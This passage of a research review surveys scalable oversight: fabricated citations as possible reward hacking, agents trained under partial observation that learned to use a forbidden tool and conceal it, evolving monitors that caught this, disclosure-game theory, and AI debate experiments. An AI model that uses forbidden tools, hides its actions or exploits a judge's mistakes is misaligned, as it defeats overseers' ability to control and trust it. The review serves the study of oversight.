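Invented citations give weaker evidence. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and 56.7% after. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained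 models than in the others.

A preference model given only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, preferred the post-trained answers 86% of the time, because they contained more citations. However, post-training didn't increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, contrary to Naboulsi's prediction. The study also never varied the reward, so the models may simply have learned to follow instructions to provide sources. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven".

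Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained agents with rewards based on partial information. In a search task, the reward depended on the final answer, and the agents had access to a forbidden tool that supplied correct answers. In a role-playing task, a user asked the agent about its hidden motive or about a mistake that only the agent knew it had made. The table shows the results of training three small models to maximise the reward.

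| Model | Forbidden tool use, before → after | Undisclosed tool use, before → after | Deception in role-play, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.1% → 14.6% | 88.3% → 93.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 80.9% → 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 5.2% | 69.0% → 30.9% |

The search results support the theory well. An action that the reward ignored but that improved the visible result went from very rare to nearly universal. The agents usually didn't pass off the tool's answers as ordinary search results, perhaps because the reward gave them little reason to.

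Li, Liu and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but their figures for role-playing show it falling in two of the three models, and by more than half in Qwen3-8B. So training with an overseer who sees only part of the work doesn't always make an AI more deceptive. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the learned policy with the best possible one and doesn't imply that deception will rise or fall during training.

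The proposed remedy is a monitor, another language model that reads the full record of what the agent did and quotes evidence of any deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. The monitor keeps training alongside the agent. With this system, forbidden tool use fell to 0.0% in all three models, and they answered between 38.2% and 47.4% of questions correctly without the tool. A monitor with 3 billion parameters supervised the 8-billion-parameter agent about as well as a larger monitor did.

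This closes the information gap because the monitor can see everything the evaluator missed. Monitors that did not keep learning were much less reliable, even with access to the agent's record. When one such monitor supervised Qwen3-4B, the agent still used the forbidden tool 99.7% of the time, and the rate of undisclosed use was 24.0%, compared with 7.4% when trained with no monitor. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that an agent tries many phrasings during training, and once one gets past a fixed monitor, the reward reinforces it.

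## What a judge can infer from evidence the arguers choose to show

An overseer who cannot read an agent's full record depends on someone else to choose which evidence to show. The overseer can check that this evidence is genuine, but genuine evidence can still mislead if the omitted evidence supports the opposite conclusion.

Economists studied this problem long before AI researchers did, mostly in cases where sellers know more about a product than buyers do. In a disclosure game, an informed party can show or withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

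### Why silence can force disclosure

Suppose an agent has tested a backup and holds a report rating it from 1 (useless) to 5 (perfect). The agent wants an engineer to think as highly of the backup as possible, and it can either show the report or stay silent. The engineer initially considers all five ratings equally likely. If the agent stays silent, the engineer assumes the average of the ratings that an agent might still be hiding.

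| Ratings that silence might hide | What the engineer assumes | Highest rating, which gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

An agent rated 5 shows its report because the judge would otherwise take it for a 3. Silence then suggests a lower rating, which gives an agent rated 4 more reason to disclose, and so on down the scale. Only an agent rated 1 has nothing to gain from disclosing, so the judge can infer its rating from its silence.

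Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. If an honest seller promises "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Buyers who assume the worst quality consistent with a seller's statement therefore infer the true quality.

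In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can be as vague as he likes but never says anything false. In equilibrium, he discloses everything that matters to the purchase. The proof assumes that the buyer responds sensibly to any report. Without this assumption, there is another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman has no reason to make an informative one.

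The buyer also has to understand the evidence. Grossman points out that a doctor might need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could more quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but that claim is too vague to verify. Disclosure can therefore close an information gap without narrowing a capability gap.

### When the agent may have nothing to show

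Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can check both each piece of evidence and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Often nobody can check that statement. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the firm's earnings. One is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information to release.

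Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the agent tested the backup, and an agent that didn't test it has no way to prove this. Agents with ratings of 3, 4 or 5 still disclose them, but agents with a 1 or a 2 now stay silent. Untested backups make up 50% of all cases and have an average quality of 3. Hidden ratings of 1 and 2 make up another 20% and average 1.5. On hearing nothing, the engineer should therefore assume

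(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57.

The engineer rates a backup with no reported score between 2 and 3, so an agent with a 2 gains by hiding it and an agent with a 3 gains by showing it. As a result, the engineer overrates the bad backups and somewhat underrates the untested ones, even though the agents responsible for the untested ones have hidden nothing.

If the chance of a test rises to 90%, only agents with a 1 hide their report, and the engineer assumes about 1.7 when shown no report. But as long as there is any chance that the agent has no report, an agent with a 1 does better by hiding it.

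The engineer could solve this problem without seeing any results, by keeping an independent record of whether the test ran. If no result was reported, the engineer could then infer a 1 if the test had run, but would otherwise conclude only that nobody knew the value. The second log that Dai and colleagues tested could serve this purpose because it recorded the programs an agent ran.

### When the judge can read only part of the evidence

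Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of evidence. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that each hidden piece is no better than the worst one shown.

A judge can learn very little from evidence that an arguer has chosen to show. Suppose an agent has run ten independent checks on a backup system. A good system passes each check with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.5. The engineer judging the system starts with even odds that it is good and can read only three results. The agent shows three passes.

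If the agent had picked the three checks at random, their passing would favour a good system by (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8 to 1, and the engineer could be 85% confident that the system is good. But an agent that picks the best three can show three passes whenever at least three of the ten checks succeeded, which is almost certain with a good system and 94.5% likely with a bad one. The engineer should then be only about 51% confident, even though every result shown is real.

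So to interpret the three passes, the engineer needs to verify each one and also know how many checks the agent ran and how it chose which ones to show. If the agent could keep running checks until three passed, and report only those, the passes would be even weaker evidence.

### What an opponent adds

An opponent who wants the engineer to reject the system, and who can also show three of the same ten results, would look for failures. If the opponent can find no more than two, the engineer's confidence in the system should rise to about 94%. If the opponent shows three failures, that confidence should fall to about 7%. Both sides choose results that favor their case, but the engineer learns much more from the two selections together than from either one alone, because an opponent's inability to find evidence is informative.

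*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons well about strategy, knows which facts are relevant and knows what the parties want. If the decision-maker lacks this skill or knowledge, competition is generally not enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

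The five ratings show why opposition matters. Suppose a naive engineer always takes silence to mean a 3, an average backup. An agent working alone would disclose a 4 or a 5 and hide a 1 or a 2, and a second agent that also wanted a high rating would do the same. But an opponent who wanted a low rating would disclose the 1 or the 2, and both would stay silent about a 3, so even the naive engineer would be right every time. An opponent could also solve the problem of the engineer not knowing whether the test was run, provided the opponent has the report whenever the agent does. If the agent alone has it, the opponent can only point out that a report might exist.

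Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is costly, adding another informed party can leave the person receiving the information worse off, because each party may disclose less when it expects the other to disclose more. An AI debater faces a kind of disclosure cost if it must use some of its limited turns to present each piece of evidence.

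### Debates over features the judge cannot see

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) applies similar ideas to AI debate. In its model, a world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is what value some function *f* of those features takes. Two debaters see the whole world, and each proposes an answer between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge can verify it.

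The judge starts with accurate beliefs about which worlds are likely and updates them on the revealed features. Call the judge's final estimate *f̂*. A debater who answered *a* against an opponent who answered *b* receives

|*f̂* − *b*| − |*f̂* − *a*|,

so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

The true answer wins the debate if it depends on no more than *N* features, where *N* is the number each debater can reveal. Suppose the question is whether all three files in a backup are intact, and each debater can reveal three. Either debater can show the judge every file, whatever the other does, so neither can gain by giving a false answer.

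Suppose two debaters argue about whether ten files are all intact, and each can reveal only three facts. All ten files are intact, but the judge initially gives each one an independent 50% chance of being so. The honest debater shows three intact files, and the other reveals irrelevant facts, such as the temperature of the server room. Seven files remain unseen, so the judge puts the probability that all ten are intact at 1/2⁷, which is less than 1%, and the debater who answered "no" wins. Kovařík and Carey prove that even one unrevealed feature can produce the largest possible error if the judge initially gave it no chance of having the value that the correct answer requires.

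That failure depends on a naive judge. Kovařík and Carey mention in a footnote that their judge ignores that debaters choose their evidence strategically. A judge who took this into account would notice that the dishonest debater could see all ten files, needed only one corrupt file to win, and didn't show one. This judge could conclude that all ten were intact.

Strategic reasoning doesn't help the judge answer every question. Suppose the question is whether the number of corrupt files is odd, and there are more files than the two debaters can reveal together. If each file has a 50% chance of being corrupt, the judge stays at 50% until the last file is revealed. If corruption is rare, the naive judge is always confident that no more corrupt files will appear, and so switches between "even" and "odd" each time one does.

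A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. For example, one debater might reveal a disk error that would ruin the backup, and the other would then have to use a turn to show that somebody replaced the disk beforehand. In a harsher version, the other debater needs several turns to explain away each alarming fact.

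Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result depends on who speaks last. If reversing the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But passing this check doesn't show that the result is right. In the example with ten intact files, the naive judge reaches the same wrong answer in either order.

### How much a longer debate helps

Longer debates help most when the evidence consists of independent pieces that each shift the odds. Each debater's best strategy is to show the strongest pieces for their own side, so the judge's error comes from the pieces neither debater has shown. Suppose ten records each double the odds that a claim is true, while one record divides them by 100. Together, the eleven records favour the claim by about 10 to 1. But if each debater has only one turn to show a record, a judge who started with even odds ends up 50 to 1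 against the claim. The judge ends up favouring the claim only when each debater has at least seven turns.

Kovařík and Carey also study debates in which each turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature, much as someone might learn a person's city before their street. They assume that the features matter progressively less, with the *i*th able to change the answer by at most *L*/2ⁱ. Their proof shows that a debater with *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns can keep the error to at most

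*L*(*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

With *L* = 1, the error is at most 0.19 when each arguer has ten turns, and at most about 0.02 when each has 36. (The proposition states a simpler bound, *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, but the proof doesn't establish it for short debates because of a slip in the last line of algebra.) The result is encouraging for questions where a few features dominate, but it doesn't cover the question about ten files, where any one file can reverse the answer.

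### Judging an image from a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tested this kind of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Two players saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The players chose their moves with a search algorithm that simulated 10,000 continuations per move and could query the judge's network.

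In the main version, the liar had to name a digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge chose between the two players' digits. The liar tried all nine wrong digits in separate games and won the image if any of them fooled the judge. In another version, which was harder for the honest player, the liar named nothing in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
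|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in both versions, but with four pixels most of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one wrong digit. An honest player who knows the liar is arguing for an 8 can look for pixels that rule out an 8, instead of ruling out every other digit.

The rules also limited what the honest player could prove, because players could reveal only pixels of the written digit, not the blank background. Successful lies were concentrated on a few pairs of digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The honest player could have refuted that lie by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, had the rules allowed it. A log that records only successful operations would limit an honest debater in much the same way.

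Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two people discuss whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Players can make claims about any part of the image, but each may reveal only one pixel. If one lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so declining to reveal it amounts to accepting the claim. The honest player usually won in informal play, but Irving and colleagues ran no formal experiment.

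### Does the opponent matter, or only the judge?

The digit experiment compared debate with random pixels, but not with a single player choosing pixels to support its own answer. A recent replication added this single-player comparison, called consultancy. The researchers used images of digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles, both in their original form and altered to remove the simplest statistical cues. They divided each image into 36 cells and revealed four. Here, the first player could name any label and its only goal was to convince the judge, so the main measure was how often that label was correct.

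The researchers also varied how hard the players optimised. At full strength, a player always chose the best available cells for its purpose. Weaker players chose at random from a larger set of good options. At the weakest setting, the cells were random, and the player named the label that the judge rated highest on average across all possible selections. The table shows the results for a judge trained only on random cells.

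| Images | Weakest players | Full-strength consultancy | Full-strength debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Making the consultant stronger reduced accuracy on every set of images, because the consultant got better at finding rare combinations of real cells that misled the judge. Adding an opponent prevented most of this loss. But debate between full-strength players was never much more accurate than debate between the weakest players, and was sometimes less accurate, so the opponent seems to have protected the judge from manipulation more than it helped the judge find good evidence.

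When the researchers then trained judges on the cells that players actually chose, and told them which label the first player was defending, debate's advantage largely disappeared. On the original digits, the first player's label was correct 94.4% of the time with consultancy and at most 94.1% with debate. On the altered clothing images, the figures were 75.5% and at most 76.2%. This fits Milgrom and Roberts' finding that a decision-maker who understands the parties' strategies may not need competition between them.

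An overseer may not be able to train such a judge, however. The researchers trained theirs on the correct label for every image. Irving and colleagues had kept their judge fixed because training it alongside the players would assume knowledge of the truth, and debate is meant to work without that knowledge. An overseer could train a judge on questions with known answers, but the judge might not recognise the tricks that players use on other questions. The players in both image experiments also couldn't explain their evidence, which may matter more when the judge is reading a document than when it is looking at a few pixels.

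## Debate when only the debaters can read the source

The players in the image experiments could only point to parts of a picture. Debaters arguing about a text can also explain what their evidence means, and much of the experimental work on AI debate has tested whether this helps a judge who cannot read the text.

These experiments usually use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers choose hard questions, which most people get wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds but get right with unlimited time. They assign one debater the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write. General knowledge helps the judge little with obscure fiction, and in 91% of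 Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in each answer.

### What a verified quotation establishes

A debater who could invent passages could easily support a wrong answer, so the judge needs a way to tell real quotations from false ones. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a program that searches the story for each quotation and marks it as verified if the words match exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. They told judges to trust only verified quotations, but AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones too.

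A matching quote shows that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) includes an example in which the question is about an alien ship's main concern. Writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship tells its passengers that its masters "will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition". One writer correctly concluded that the ship wanted to deliver the passengers to its masters unharmed. The other concluded that the masters were probably bounty hunters, who would want their captives in good condition.

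In one rebuttal, a debater pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A single quotation could disprove this claim, though none could prove it. If the opponent doesn't produce one, a judge who can't read the story has some evidence that the claim is true, for the same reason that silence is informative in a disclosure game.

Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately, using an AI judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, and least accurate when it saw only the arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations made the dishonest side more persuasive. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because they thought this was closer to how people use language models.

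### Two early experiments that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers, who served as judges, 90 seconds with the whole story. The researchers hired 14 writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers in up to 500 characters and to support each argument with one to three quotations. In some rounds the judges also saw both sides' quotations, and in others both the quotations and the arguments.

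On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. About a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

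The two-turn experiment added rebuttals and allowed more time. Sixteen freelancers, the better-performing half of a pool of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues made abstaining more attractive, judges gave wrong answers about equally often with the arguments (13.3%) and without them (13.7%).

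### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, and they used better debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, and a consultant arguing alone could write twice as much. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

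Khan and colleagues used AI debaters instead. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and a consultant again had twice as many words per turn as a debater.

| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Crowdworkers | 90 seconds | 73.3% (story and quotations) | 71.7% |
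| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelancers | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% (story and quotations) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Quotations only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 54% (consultancy) | 76% |

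In Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The AI judge was right 48% of the time with the same information, and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story.

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit when the earlier experiments did not: their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect a reply; their judges could ask questions; and their judges could not skim the story and ignore the debate. Khan and colleagues' results count against the first two. Their human judges were as accurate when they read a finished debate as when they could question the debaters, and their AI judges did best after only one or two rounds.

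That leaves the hidden story as the most likely explanation, but the comparison also changed between the 2022 experiments and the later ones. In 2022, judges without the arguments still had quotations chosen by both sides. In the later experiments, a judge without a debate had one side's case or nothing. The early results suggest that arguments add little to a good set of quotations. The later ones suggest that hearing from two sides is better than hearing from one. Both could be true, and the test in which an AI judge did best with quotations alone supports the finding that arguments add little.

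### How judges went wrong

Consultancy failed mostly because judges could not obtain the evidence against the consultant's answer. Michael and colleagues found this problem in 52% of the mistaken consultancies with human consultants, and Khan and colleagues found it in 74% of theirs. If a judge asks for contrary evidence and receives none, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or whether there isn't any. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time.

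When judges reached the wrong answer, the most common problem was that the honest debater had argued poorly. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater chose quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. The story often contained a line that would have settled the question, but the debater never quoted it. Judges also made avoidable mistakes. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had just persuaded them.

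GPT-4 lied poorly, which explains much of the odd result in the fourth row of the table. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the correct one. Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looked safer than it would with a better liar. Michael and colleagues also started collecting debates several months before consultancies, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

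An overseer could act only on confident verdicts. When Khan and colleagues accepted only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. But in the other study, judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time. AI judges were consistently overconfident.

### Do better debaters help the judge?

If AI systems become more persuasive, an overseer needs a method that makes judgments more accurate as they do. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Debate improved accuracy because persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

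Earlier work had selected persuasive arguments without training the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself about stories the judge could not read. The reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's assigned answer, so the debater's training did not require anyone to know which answer was correct. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on people's judgments from earlier experiments. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time.

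Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads the case for each answer side by side but neither consultant sees the other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage seems to have come from letting the judge compare two cases, and little from the debaters' rebuttals. However, the debaters were small models and may not have been very good at rebuttal.

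*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an earlier experiment without rebuttals, which trained versions of Anthropic's language model Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy, so the gain probably came from training the judge. That training required the correct answers to the training questions, which an overseer may not have.

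All of these experiments assigned the answers, but an AI in ordinary use picks its own. Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the AI choose, and compared a lone consultant with a debater who faced an opponent. Judges believed the consultant equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When there was an opponent, they were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject an incorrect one. Rewarding the AI for convincing the judge would therefore reinforce its mistakes more often in consultancy than in debate.

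### Does hiding the story rig the comparison?

A judge who cannot read the story has almost nothing to go on except the debate, so nearly any source of relevant quotations should beat an unaided guess. Kenton and colleagues objected in their 2024 study that this makes it easy for debate to look useful.

Khan and colleagues got poor results from debate before they settled on stories hidden from the judge. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, and on nine of them it did worse than when it answered alone. Claude 2, a weaker model, did not benefit from judging GPT-4's debates either.

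Researchers give several reasons for hiding the text from the judge. A judge who can work out the answer alone may ignore the debate, and then researchers learn little about debate. Hiding the text also lets them use the strongest available model as the judge, which mattered because weaker models were poor at weighing arguments. Models told to defend a wrong answer in a subject such as mathematics often conceded, which made the judge's job too easy, but a long story usually contains something that a debater can quote in support of either answer.

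Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story from the judge imitates judging a system that knows far more, but they are unsure how far their results extend to differences in reasoning. Radhakrishnan expected capability gaps to be closer to the problem overseers will eventually face, but information gaps seemed easier to study with 2023 models and might have similar dynamics.

These are good reasons to start with hidden stories, but they don't answer the objection. The objection is weaker when the overseer really can't see the source. If a backup log contains customers' private data and the engineer isn't allowed to read it, the engineer is in much the same position as the judge, and the hidden story isn't a proxy for anything else.

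The engineer would still need to compare debate with a stronger baseline than an unaided guess. One option is to ask each side for its best quotations without commentary, which might work better than a debate. Either method would depend on a trusted program that could search the whole log and confirm that a quoted line was there. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

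The evidence for the answer must also fit into a few quotations. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. That is encouraging for long documents, but a few quotations would be of little use if the claim depended on thousands of lines that each mattered slightly.

### People judging with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues hid nothing from their judges. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. One statement in each pair was true. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words.

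The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each judge picked a statement before reading a debate and again afterwards. The project involved 507 people, who each judged only one case.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, but fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. The opponent therefore seems to have helped even though the judges had no hidden text to ask about. But there were only two answers, so a judge who abandoned a false belief and guessed would be right 50% of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from making judges doubt their beliefs without persuading them of the truth. The 57.6% is also far below the 84% and 88% from the hidden-story experiments, although the questions are too different for a direct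 comparison.

Carro and colleagues asked another group about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is not statistical evidence for this. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when they combined several people's verdicts in a weighted vote.

Among AI judges that weren't instructed to adopt a belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both already knew most of the answers, so debate could overturn more correct judgments than it could fix incorrect ones. An AI judge that can't read a story has far fewer correct beliefs to lose, which may be one reason debate so clearly helped the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

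### A critic that knows better than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, studied when debate helps an AI judge that can see the whole problem. One AI proposed a solution to a problem in logic, mathematics or programming. A critic then agreed or disagreed with it and explained why, and in a full debate the two could exchange rebuttals. The judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was correct.

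The table shows the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Solution and further explanation | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
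| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

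Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. Their version of consultancy let the proposer explain further, which lowered the judge's score in all three mathematics rows. Compared with showing the judge the solution alone, debate made a clear difference in only four rows. Rebuttals added little in any of them, which fits the double consultancy result.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge could check the critic's reasoning instead of just summarising it. It mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions, because the critic could point to something specific, such as a test case that made a program fail.

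Even the more capable judges may not have checked very much. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that the judges were probably often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

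A commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like an aid to grading than an opponent in a debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was not adversarial and said they hoped to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats under training. The difference matters because a critic that gains from misleading the judge might exploit the judge's trust.

Their main condition helps to explain the hidden-story results. Debaters who have read the story will nearly always be better than the judge at recognising the right answer, so hiding the text creates the advantage that debate seems to need. Hiding it also removes the judge's best way to notice when a debater is wrong, which leaves an honest opponent and verified quotations as the main protections.

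### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an AI is trained on a judge's verdicts for many steps. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses an AI judge in place of human evaluators. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

The AI in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In ordinary RLAIF, the AI solved a mathematics problem and the judge decided eight times whether the answer was right. The AI's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In debate, a copy of the AI wrote a critique before the judge decided, and the copy's reward was the share of unfavourable verdicts. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure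 the results.

Under ordinary RLAIF, the reward kept rising while the AI's accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to whether the answers were correct. With debate, that relationship stayed stable for much longer and the AI kept most of what it had learned. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under RLAIF and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

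The stability matters more than the two extra points, because an overseer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. However, the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the AI to solve problems. Slower training may partly explain why the judge's verdicts took longer to get worse.

The critic could also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits could also stop a critic from explaining a real error properly. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

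The judge in this experiment could read the whole problem and, in principle, check every step of the solution. A hidden source would make the word limit more restrictive, because the critic would have to fit both its quotations and its explanation within it. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters with a hidden story, they assigned the debaters' answers, so they measured whether the judge could identify the correct answer but not whether the AI learned to give it. It is therefore still unclear whether debate would keep an AI's own answers accurate during training if only the AI and its critic could read the source.

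## Debate when the judge can check a few facts

A judge who cannot read a whole source may still be able to look up a few facts in it. For example, an engineer might have time to open one backup file but not a thousand. Much of the theory of debate is about how much a judge can verify with a few lookups, which depends a lot on who chooses them.

### Narrowing a dispute to one file

Suppose a backup has 1,024 files, and two AIs disagree about whether the number of corrupt ones is odd. In Kovařík and Carey's setup, debaters can only reveal facts, so the judge can make no progress on this question until they have revealed every file. The question becomes easy if the debaters can also make claims about files the judge has not opened.

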